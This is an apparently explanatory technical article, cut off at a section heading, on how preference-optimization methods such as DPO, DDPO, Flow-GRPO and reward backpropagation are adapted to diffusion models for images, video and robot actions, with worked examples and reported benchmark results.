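# Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models of Images, Video and Robot Actions

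## What preference optimization does and how diffusion models generate

Preference optimization is a family of training methods that adjust a generative model so that people rate its outputs more highly. These methods start with a model already trained to imitate a large body of data. People compare some of its outputs, or another model trained to predict human judgments scores them, and further training makes the preferred kinds of output more likely. Researchers developed these methods for language models, where they helped turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers have since applied them to diffusion models, which generate images, video and robot motions by removing noise step by step.

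A model trained only to imitate its data learns from the poor work in it as well as the good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but not make them. Similarly, an image model can produce a plausible picture that misses part of the prompt. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, ran preference optimization on its large base models. However, of the alignment papers the survey counted on Google Scholar in July 2025, 98% concerned language models and 2% diffusion models.

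### Preference pairs and reward models

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt c. A rater has marked one output as better (the winner, x_w) and the other as worse (the loser, x_l). For a robot, c is the situation it observes. Comparisons are popular because people often find them easier to give than expert demonstrations.

To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r(c, x), and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

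P(x_w beats x_l) = sigmoid( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A score gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring output wins 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these percentages. The preference model also assigns each output one score for all raters, which can hide disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer a photograph and the other half strongly prefer a painting, the fitted gap is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference.

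A reward model is a neural network that estimates these hidden scores. Its training minimizes −log sigmoid( r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l) ), averaged over the collected pairs. This widens the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, with the strongest effect on pairs that the network still ranks wrongly. The trained network can score any output without further human ratings, including kinds that no rater has seen, but its scores are trustworthy only for outputs resembling those in the comparisons.

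### The objective and its exact optimum

Given a reward, the standard objective balances two terms. Let p_ref be the output distribution of the reference model, meaning the frozen pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts, and let p_θ be the distribution of the model in training, whose weights are θ. Training then seeks to maximize

(average of r(c, x) over outputs of p_θ) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

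The KL divergence is the average of log( p_θ(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves diversity by preventing the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

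This objective has an exact solution, which a short calculation reveals. Define the tilted distribution

p_tilt(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(c, x)/β ) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β · log Z(c) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_tilt)

The left-hand term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when p_θ equals p_tilt. The best possible model is therefore the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β).

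Suppose that the reference model can produce only three images for some prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the tilted probabilities.

| Distribution | Image A (reward 0) | Image B (reward 1) | Image C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference |
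|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

At β = 1 all three images remain common. A model that produced only image C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30, whereas the tilted distribution achieves 0.77. At β = 0.25 the single-image model achieves 1.42 and the tilted distribution 1.44, so producing the other images adds almost nothing to the total. The objective itself can therefore reduce diversity, even if the training works perfectly.

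A small β also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose there is a fourth image, a visual glitch with a reference probability of 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 4. The glitch makes up about 2.5% of the tilted distribution at β = 1 and about 97% at β = 0.25. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off: small values of β bring higher reward, less diversity and a greater risk of exploiting flaws in the reward, while large values keep the model close to the reference and limit the gains. Tilting cannot raise a reference probability of exactly zero, however high the reward.

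### Two routes to the optimum in language models

We can't compute the tilted distribution directly for a real model because Z(c) is a sum over every possible text or image, so practical methods approach the distribution indirectly.

Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, work by sampling. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions or outputs.) The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the update follows the average of

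( r(c, x) − b ) · ∇ log p_θ(x | c)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights and b is a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. Outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less so. Subtracting β · log( p_θ / p_ref ) from each reward brings in the KL penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, also limits how far one update can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, describe as a lighter alternative, generates several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group containing images A, B and C once each, the results are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This is online training: every round needs fresh samples from the current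 model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the tilted distribution and solved it for the reward:

r(c, x) = β · log( p_tilt(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ) + β · log Z(c)

Any model therefore defines an implicit reward through its log-ratio to the reference model. The awkward term log Z(c) is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model ignores such constants. Putting the implicit reward into the reward-model loss, with p_θ in place of p_tilt, yields a loss on pairs alone:

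L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β · log( p_θ(x_w | c) / p_ref(x_w | c) ) − β · log( p_θ(x_l | c) / p_ref(x_l | c) ) )

The inversion works in the three-image example. At β = 1, the log-ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference is −0.77 for image A and 1.23 for image C. The difference is 2, the same as the difference between the two images' rewards.

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarization and dialogue. The training is offline, since it uses a fixed set of pairs. The loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can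 fall while the winner and the loser both become less probable.

PPO, GRPO and DPO all share one requirement, which is the value of log p_θ(x | c) for a particular output x.

### How a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual destruction of data by noise. Take a clean training example x_0 and a sample of pure Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and blend them:

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

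The time t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the coefficients α_t and σ_t set the shares of data and noise at each moment. As Lai and colleagues explain, this formula covers both older diffusion models, in which α_t² + σ_t² = 1, and flow matching, in which α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. The flow-matching choice, also known as rectified flow, is simpler, and the formulas below use it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Flow-GRPO* that recent image and video models use it too.

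Under this choice x_t moves in a straight line from data to noise, with the constant velocity ε − x_0. A network v_θ(x_t, t, c) sees only the blend, the time and the prompt, and has to predict that velocity. Its error is the denoising loss:

ℓ_θ(x_0, c) = average over t and ε of w(t) · ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖²

where w(t) is a weight on each noise level, often simply 1. Many older models predict the noise ε instead. The difference is mostly one of bookkeeping, since a predicted velocity v implies an estimate of the clean output, x_t − t·v, and an estimate of the noise, x_t + (1 − t)·v.

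Many different pairs of data and noise could have produced the same blend, so the best prediction is an average over all of them. Near t = 1 this average is vague, and a single jump from noise to data would give a blur. Generation therefore proceeds in small steps. It starts from pure noise x_1 and repeats

x_next = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

with a step size Δ until t reaches 0. The states along the way form the denoising trajectory. Early diffusion models typically needed about 1,000 steps, whereas the default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned, is 40.

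This procedure is deterministic: the same starting noise and prompt always give the same output. A random version exists as well. At each step it removes some additional estimated noise and then puts fresh noise in its place:

x_next = x_t − Δ · ( v_θ + (g_t² / 2t) · ε_est ) + g_t · √Δ · z

Here ε_est is the noise estimate x_t + (1 − t)·v_θ, z is a new Gaussian sample, and g_t sets the amount of randomness. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses g_t = a · √( 2t/(1 − t) ), so that raising a from 0 to 1 moves from the deterministic sampler to the standard random one. With an accurate network and small steps, every value of a produces the same distribution of outputs. However, a random step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so its probability density is easy to write down, while a deterministic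 step has only one possible result and therefore no useful density.

Most text-to-image models add classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. During training the prompt is replaced by an empty one, ∅, about 10% of the time, so the same network learns to generate with and without a prompt. During generation the sampler combines both predictions:

v_guided = v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + ω · ( v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) )

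At ω = 1 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values amplify the prompt's effect on the prediction, which improves the match to the prompt and usually reduces diversity. A deployed image model's outputs may therefore be less varied even before any preference training begins. Guidance also complicates preference training. Choi and colleagues point out that it doubles the computation needed for sampling, and that the guided outputs follow a sharper distribution than the one whose likelihood the training tries to estimate.

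The trajectory's endpoint, x_0, depends on the domain. For images, x_0 is usually a latent, a compressed array that a separate decoder network turns into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a latent of 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432 colour values. For video, x_0 is a block of frames that the model denoises together, so the output includes movement. For robots, x_0 is an action chunk, a short run of future motor commands, and c is the robot's current observation. A chunk of sixteen commands for a seven-jointed arm contains only 112 numbers. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for these controllers, in which noise follows a learned velocity until it becomes an action, although the survey uses the opposite time direction.

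### The likelihood obstacle

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a single pass through the network computes all of them. This is why PPO, GRPO and DPO suit language models well. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that policy-gradient algorithms assume exactly computable likelihoods, an assumption that diffusion models violate.

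A diffusion model does have a likelihood. For the deterministic sampler it is

log p_θ(x_0 | c) = log N(x_1) + ∫ div v_θ(x_t, t, c) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Evaluating the likelihood means running the flow backwards from the output x_0 to the noise x_1 that would have produced it, and computing the density N of that noise under a standard Gaussian. The integral then corrects for how the flow stretches and squeezes space along the way. The divergence, div v_θ, measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart at each moment. The likelihood is harder to compute for the random sampler, because countless trajectories end in the same output and the likelihood is a sum over all of them.

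Computing a likelihood is slow for two reasons. An accurate integral takes 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the network, according to Ai, He and colleagues (2025) in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*. Each of those points also requires the divergence, which is a sum of one derivative for each number in the output. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) report in *StAD* that the computation needed for an exact divergence grows with the square of the output's size. Random probing reduces that growth to linear, but the result is noisy. DPO would need four such likelihoods for each pair, for the winner and the loser under both models, and training would have to differentiate through two of them at every update.

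This problem is more serious for larger outputs, and newer methods need less computation. Ai and colleagues trained a network to predict the accumulated divergence along with the sampling path, so that computing a likelihood took only a few evaluations on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Robot actions are smaller still. In *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026), computing the exact divergence takes one backward pass per action dimension, and a learned approximation adds only about 5% to training time. Methods for large image and video models usually avoid the integral.

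A common substitute for the log-likelihood log p_θ(x_0 | c) is the denoising loss ℓ_θ(x_0, c). With the weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t, the negative of this loss is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, up to a constant that does not depend on the model. Roughly, the model assigns high probability to outputs that it denoises well. Other weights, including the usual w(t) = 1, do not give a strict bound but often serve the same purpose.

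Researchers have found four main ways around the obstacle. Policy-gradient methods can treat each random denoising step as a separate decision with a known Gaussian density, so they don't need the likelihood of the finished output. If the reward is a differentiable network, training can backpropagate its gradient through the sampler to the model's weights. Diffusion-DPO keeps the DPO loss on preference pairs but replaces its log-likelihood terms with differences in denoising loss. A more recent group of methods, including DiffusionNFT, generates and scores new outputs, as reinforcement learning does. These methods then add noise to the outputs again and use the denoising loss to train the model towards those with high rewards and away from those with low rewards.

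## Treating denoising as a sequence of decisions

Policy-gradient methods for diffusion models avoid computing the likelihood of the finished image by treating each random denoising step as an action. Generating an image in fifty steps therefore involves fifty actions, followed by one reward.

Reinforcement learning describes such problems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, moves to a new state and collects rewards. Denoising fits this description as follows.

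| Element | In denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt c, the time t and the current noisy output x_t |
| Action | The next, slightly cleaner output x_next |
| Policy | A Gaussian over x_next, whose mean μ_θ(x_t, t, c) comes from the network |
| Transition | Deterministic: the x_next that the model drew becomes part of the next state |
| Reward | r(c, x_0) after the last step, zero at every earlier step |

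In the random sampler described earlier, the Gaussian has standard deviation g_t · √Δ, so

log p_θ(x_next | x_t, c) = −‖ x_next − μ_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² / (2 g_t² Δ) + constant

The log-probability of a whole trajectory is the sum of these terms, apart from the starting noise, which does not depend on the weights. The policy gradient is then the average, over sampled trajectories, of

( r(c, x_0) − b ) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_next | x_t, c)

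This average gives the gradient of the expected reward without ever computing the probability of a finished image.

For a single coordinate of the latent, the network might output a mean of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the random draw might be 0.42. Training then moves the mean towards 0.42 if the finished image scores above the baseline b, and away from 0.42 if it scores below. Over many images, the model learns to make the random deviations that tend to precede good results. The reward can be any procedure that returns a number, because training never differentiates through it.

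Sampling is slow, so implementations often make several updates with each batch of images. After the first update the weights have changed, and the images come from a slightly outdated policy. The ratio ρ_t = p_θ(x_next | x_t, c) / p_old(x_next | x_t, c) corrects for this. PPO's clipped objective also removes the incentive to move too far from the old policy. At each step, training maximizes

min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

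where the advantage A measures how much better the image turned out than expected. For a good image, the objective stops growing once the step has become 1 + ε times as probable as it was. For a bad one, it stops once the step's probability has fallen by the fraction ε. If each batch serves for only one update, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out. Otherwise the ratio is very sensitive, because a latent has so many coordinates. In a latent of 16,384 numbers, moving every mean by 1% of the standard deviation typically changes a step's probability density by a factor of three or four.

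### DDPO and DPOK

Two groups independently published this approach in May 2023. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the rewards depended only on the image's file size after JPEG compression, one favoring smaller files and the other larger ones. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user cannot ask for it in a prompt. A third reward came from an aesthetic-quality predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

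In each round of training, Black and colleagues generated 256 images, using 50 denoising steps for each, and made four updates. The baseline was a running average of rewards for each prompt. They clipped the ratio at ε = 0.0001, which they call very small compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks. They also trained the prediction produced by classifier-free guidance, because image quality deteriorated after the first round in a simpler method that trained only the ordinary prediction.

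That simpler method, reward-weighted regression, fine-tunes the model on its own images with the usual denoising loss, giving more weight to images with high rewards. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO achieved higher rewards on both file-size tasks and on aesthetics. Part of DDPO's advantage could have come from fresher data, since the regression collected 10,000 images per round. Black and colleagues therefore tried smaller, more frequent rounds, which helped the regression up to a point, but it never matched DDPO.

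For the vision-language reward, the training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities. The original model never succeeded on some of them, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient provides no learning signal for a prompt when all its images receive the same reward, but these prompts still improved, which Black and colleagues attribute to transfer from easier ones. The improvement extended to animals, objects and activities outside the training set. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify that style.

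Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added a KL penalty. The penalty should compare the distributions of finished images, but those are just as hard to compute as the likelihood. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound:

KL( p_θ(x_0 | c) ‖ p_ref(x_0 | c) ) ≤ Σ_t average of KL( p_θ(x_next | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_next | x_t, c) )

For two Gaussians with the same variance, each term on the right is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2 g_t² Δ). This makes the penalty easy to compute, but it can also penalize changes to the denoising path that leave the final images unchanged.

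Their reward was ImageReward, a model of human judgements about images and prompts. They first used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one prompt at a time, with 20,000 generated images for each. For comparison, they also ran supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original model. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both quality and match to the prompt. Another run used the prompt "Four roses", for which the original model mostly produced pictures related to a whiskey brand of that name. After fine-tuning, the model produced flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 prompts at once raised the average from 0.13 to 0.58 with almost no change in a separate aesthetic score.

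Black and colleagues trained a single model on the four main DPOK prompts without a KL penalty and obtained higher scores than DPOK. The penalty is therefore not needed to reach a high reward. Its purpose is to preserve the model's other abilities, and both groups saw images deteriorate in some runs without it. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) extends the sequential treatment of denoising to robots, nesting the denoising steps inside the robot's own sequence of decisions.

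### Flow-GRPO

DDPO and DPOK used samplers that were already random. The usual sampler for flow-matching models is deterministic, which causes two problems for policy gradients. Its steps have no probability density, so the ratio ρ_t cannot be computed. It also produces only one continuation from any given state, so training provides no evidence about whether a different one would have been better.

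Liu and colleagues solved both problems in Flow-GRPO by replacing the deterministic process, an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with a random one, a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Simply adding noise would not work, because it would spread out the distribution of states and spoil the images. They therefore looked for an extra drift that cancels the spreading. Let p_t be the density of states at time t. Noise of strength g_t changes this density at the rate

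½ g_t² ∇²p_t = ½ g_t² ∇·( p_t ∇ log p_t )

The right-hand side describes what would happen if every state drifted away from crowded regions with velocity −½ g_t² ∇ log p_t. Adding the opposite drift cancels the effect exactly. The gradient ∇ log p_t can be obtained from the network that the model already has, since for a flow model

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −( x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ ) / t

The result is the random sampler given earlier, which has the same distribution of states at every time (the marginal) as the deterministic sampler. Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between images from the two samplers at 40 steps. However, training now depends on a particular kind of sampler, and Zheng and colleagues designed DiffusionNFT to avoid this restriction.

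The sampler needs enough noise to explore, but too much ruins the images. Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to g_t = a · √( t/(1 − t) ), where a scales the noise. At a = 0.1, the model explored little and its reward rose slowly. Increasing a to 0.7 sped up learning, but increasing it further to 1.0 didn't help. With far more noise, the images were so degraded that every reward was zero and training failed.

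PPO usually estimates the expected reward with a separate value network, which here would have to work from partly denoised images. Flow-GRPO uses GRPO, which doesn't need a value network. It generates 24 images for each prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group to get the advantages. The objective is the clipped one above, minus a KL penalty on each step. For a flow model, this penalty reduces to a weighted squared difference between the velocities predicted by the tuned model and the reference model.

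Generating the images takes much of the training time, so Liu and colleagues trained with 10 steps and returned to the usual 40 for evaluation. This made training more than four times faster and gave the same final reward. The 10-step images have colour drift and blurred details, but this matters little because an advantage depends only on how images in a group compare with one another. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a blurred picture of four still scores higher than a blurred picture of three. Both schedules also use the same network, so what it learns with 10 steps carries over to 40. With 5 steps, training was not consistently faster and was sometimes slower.

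Two of the rewards followed fixed rules. One used GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions, which checks each image with an object detector. The other, for text rendering, was based on how many characters of the requested text would have to change to match the text in the image.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
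| GenEval, position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval, matching attributes to objects | 52% | 86% |
| GenEval, object types absent from training | 64% | 90% |
| Counting five or six objects after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Text rendering | 59% | 92% |

The overall GenEval score exceeded the 84% of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time. This score somewhat overstates the improvement, because the same detector produced both the training reward and the final score. T2I-CompBench++ is a more independent check because its prompts are quite different. On that benchmark, the score for spatial relations in the image plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for numbers from 0.59 to 0.68, while the score for textures fell slightly. The model had learned something general about position and number, though less than one would conclude from GenEval alone.

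Liu and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and DPO with groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO did better than all of them, including versions that regularly collected new images. DPO with new images came second.

### DanceGRPO

In the same month, *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to older diffusion models and flow models, and to video as well as images. DanceGRPO always trained on more than 10,000 prompts, whereas the 2023 experiments used at most a few hundred at once.

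Its algorithm differs from Flow-GRPO in several ways. All the images or videos in a group start from the same noise. The network does not choose its starting noise, so sharing it removes a source of luck from the comparison. Xue and colleagues also found that separate starting noise made video training unstable. They update the model on only a subset of the denoising steps, with no loss of performance. When there are several reward models, they normalize each model's rewards within the group and add up the resulting advantages, so a reward with a large numerical range does not dominate the others. They leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference in their runs, whereas Liu and colleagues needed it to preserve image quality on the rule-based tasks and diversity on the preference task.

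DanceGRPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score on HPS-v2.1, the preference model used as the reward, from 0.239 to 0.365. DDPO reached 0.297 and DPO 0.241 in the same comparison. These are scores on the training reward, so they measure how well each method optimizes it but are weak evidence of whether people would like the images.

### What happens when rewards are nearly equal

Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also removes information about how much the rewards differ. Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four almost identical images with rewards 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 have a standard deviation of only 0.0011, but their advantages are the same. Training therefore gives both groups the same weight,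 even though the differences in the second may be only noise in the reward model.

Reward models often give very similar scores to images generated from the same prompt. Because the gradient in GRPO is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores, small differences between them can have a large effect on training. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusory advantage and regards it as a root cause of over-optimization. Wang and colleagues argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages would only slow over-optimization, since the model would still be optimizing for unreliable differences in score.

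Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, uses a model that compares two images and picks the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate against the other images in its group. Wang and colleagues report less over-optimization, and improvements of 5.84% overall and 12.69% in text rendering on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts.

Win rates do not remove the amplification, however. If the comparison model ranks four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which normalization again turns into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The method helps to the extent that direct comparisons are more reliable than small differences between separate scores. It also helps when the comparisons contradict one another. If image A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C receive equal advantages of 0.58, and training no longer distinguishes between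 them. The method requires more evaluations, since a group of 24 images contains 276 pairs.

Normalization within the group also hides how good the group is as a whole. A reward of 0.6 gets an advantage of 0.45 in the first group above, but −1.34 in a group with rewards 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) combines the usual advantage with a second one that compares each image with a running average of rewards over all of training. It also selects prompts on which the current model scores close to that average. Without this selection, the second advantage would penalize every image for a hard prompt. In the paper's tests, training on the easiest prompts made the model much worse, and training on the hardest was barely better than training on randomly chosen ones.

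### Which step earned the reward?

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO give every step of a trajectory the same advantage. Suppose the second of ten steps places a dog correctly and the ninth blurs its face. If the image still scores above average, training reinforces both steps. Over many images the error tends to cancel out, because steps that blur faces are more likely to lead to below-average images. Sharing the advantage is still inefficient, because the signal for each step also includes random variation from the other nine. In reinforcement learning, working out how much each step contributed to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

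*DenseGRPO* (2026) estimates how much each step contributed. From any intermediate state, the deterministic sampler leads to exactly one finished image, which the reward model can score. The reward for a step is the change in this score. If the image completed from the state before a step scores 0.55 and the one completed from the state after it scores 0.61, the step's reward is 0.06. These rewards add up to the final image's score minus the score of the image that the deterministic sampler would have made from the same starting noise. Completing the image after every step of a ten-step trajectory, on the same schedule, adds 45 network evaluations to the original ten. *DenseGRPO* also sets a separate noise level for each step, because a uniform level causes too much exploration at some steps and too little at others.

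*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) isolates the effect of individual denoising steps by experiment. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), the method follows a deterministic trajectory, returns to one of its states and adds noise for a single step to create several descendants. It then finishes each descendant deterministically, so any difference in their rewards must come from that step. BranchGRPO, a related method, lets the branches split again. Liu, He and Li (2026) report in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that BranchGRPO improved alignment scores by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%.

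*MixGRPO* (2025) reduces computation by making fewer steps random. It uses the SDE only inside a short window of steps and the ODE everywhere else. It trains only on the steps in the window, which moves along the trajectory as training proceeds. Training on four of ten steps, MixGRPO scored 2% to 3% higher on three evaluation measures than Flow-GRPO, which trained on all ten. A version of DPO that collected fresh images did slightly better than MixGRPO on one of the three. The gain in quality is small, so MixGRPO's main benefit is that it needs less computation.

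Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that repeating the final reward at every step adds noise and also encourages shortcuts. They divide denoising into three stages based on the noise level and how quickly the meaning of the predicted image is changing. Early steps receive a reward for moving away from the starting noise. Only the middle steps receive the preference reward, along with an incentive to explore. In the last stage, training aims for stable convergence. They report reward scores about 27% higher and diversity 8.5% higher.

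Yan and colleagues disagree about the early steps with *TempFlow-GRPO*, which gives more weight to noisier steps and so the most to the earliest ones. Both start from the observation that early states are mostly noise. Yan and colleagues conclude that the link between an early step and the final reward is too weak to learn from, whereas *TempFlow-GRPO* holds that exploration can change the most at these steps. Branching can test this directly, because it measures how much the final reward varies when only one early step changes.

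## Following the gradient of the reward

Policy-gradient methods use only the value of the reward. When the reward is a neural network, training can also use its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the image would raise or lower the reward. Methods that follow this gradient run the sampler, compute the reward of the finished image and backpropagate through the denoising steps to the model's weights. They don't need to compute the probability of an image or of a denoising step.

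With the deterministic sampler, the prompt, the starting noise x_1 and the weights together fix the output x_0. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the reward as a sum over denoising steps:

∇_θ r(c, x_0) = Σ_t ( ∂r/∂x_0 ) · ( ∂x_0/∂x_next ) · ( ∂x_next/∂θ )

Here ∂x_next/∂θ measures how the weights affect the state that one step produces, ∂x_0/∂x_next how that state affects the finished output, and ∂r/∂x_0 how the output affects the score. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, ∂r/∂x_0 contains 16,384 derivatives per image, one for each number in the latent, whereas a policy gradient uses a single score per image.

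### How far back to go

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every network layer at every denoising step. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that storing them for Stable Diffusion with 50 steps would take about 1 terabyte of GPU memory, even for one image at a time. Their method, AlignProp, reduces the memory in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. This cuts the number of trained parameters from about 800 million to 800,000 and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This brings the total down to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the processing per training step.

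The first method of this kind, reward feedback learning (ReFL), avoids backpropagating through the long chain of denoising steps. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored the clean image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts at each of 40 denoising steps. Their reward model gave all the predictions low scores until about step 15, but after step 30 its scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random point in the last ten steps, predicts the clean image directly from there and backpropagates through that prediction alone. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues also trained on real images with the ordinary denoising loss. Human raters preferred ReFL's images to those of the original model in about 59% of comparisons.

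Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). DRaFT always finishes the image before scoring it, and its variant DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K sampling steps. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a model trained on human comparisons between images, and found that backpropagating through fewer steps worked better.

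| Method | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT through all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT through the last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT through the last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT through the last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT through the last step | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results of long chains to exploding gradients. The factor ∂x_0/∂x_next is a product of matrices, one for each later step, so if every step stretched the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would multiply it by about 117. Limiting the gradient's size helped but did not fully solve the problem. Training on the last step alone still changes the whole image, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights partway through sampling, the weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially.

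DRaFT-LV, the most efficient version of DRaFT, twice adds a little fresh noise to the finished image and removes it, then sums the reward gradients. It learned about twice as fast as the one-step version, with about 10% more computation, and reached a score of 0.354.

The three papers differ on where to cut the chain. Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone was very unstable, whereas Clark and colleagues recommend it. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through the full chain made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs, so AlignProp draws a new random K between 0 and 50 for each update. This reached an HPSv2 score of 3.30 in their tests, compared with 2.91 for the last step alone. These scores appear to be on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues. If so, the one-step run by Clark and colleagues ended higher than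 AlignProp's best. The one-step run in the AlignProp comparison may have needed more training, although the two studies also used different base models and prompts.

### Speed compared with policy gradients

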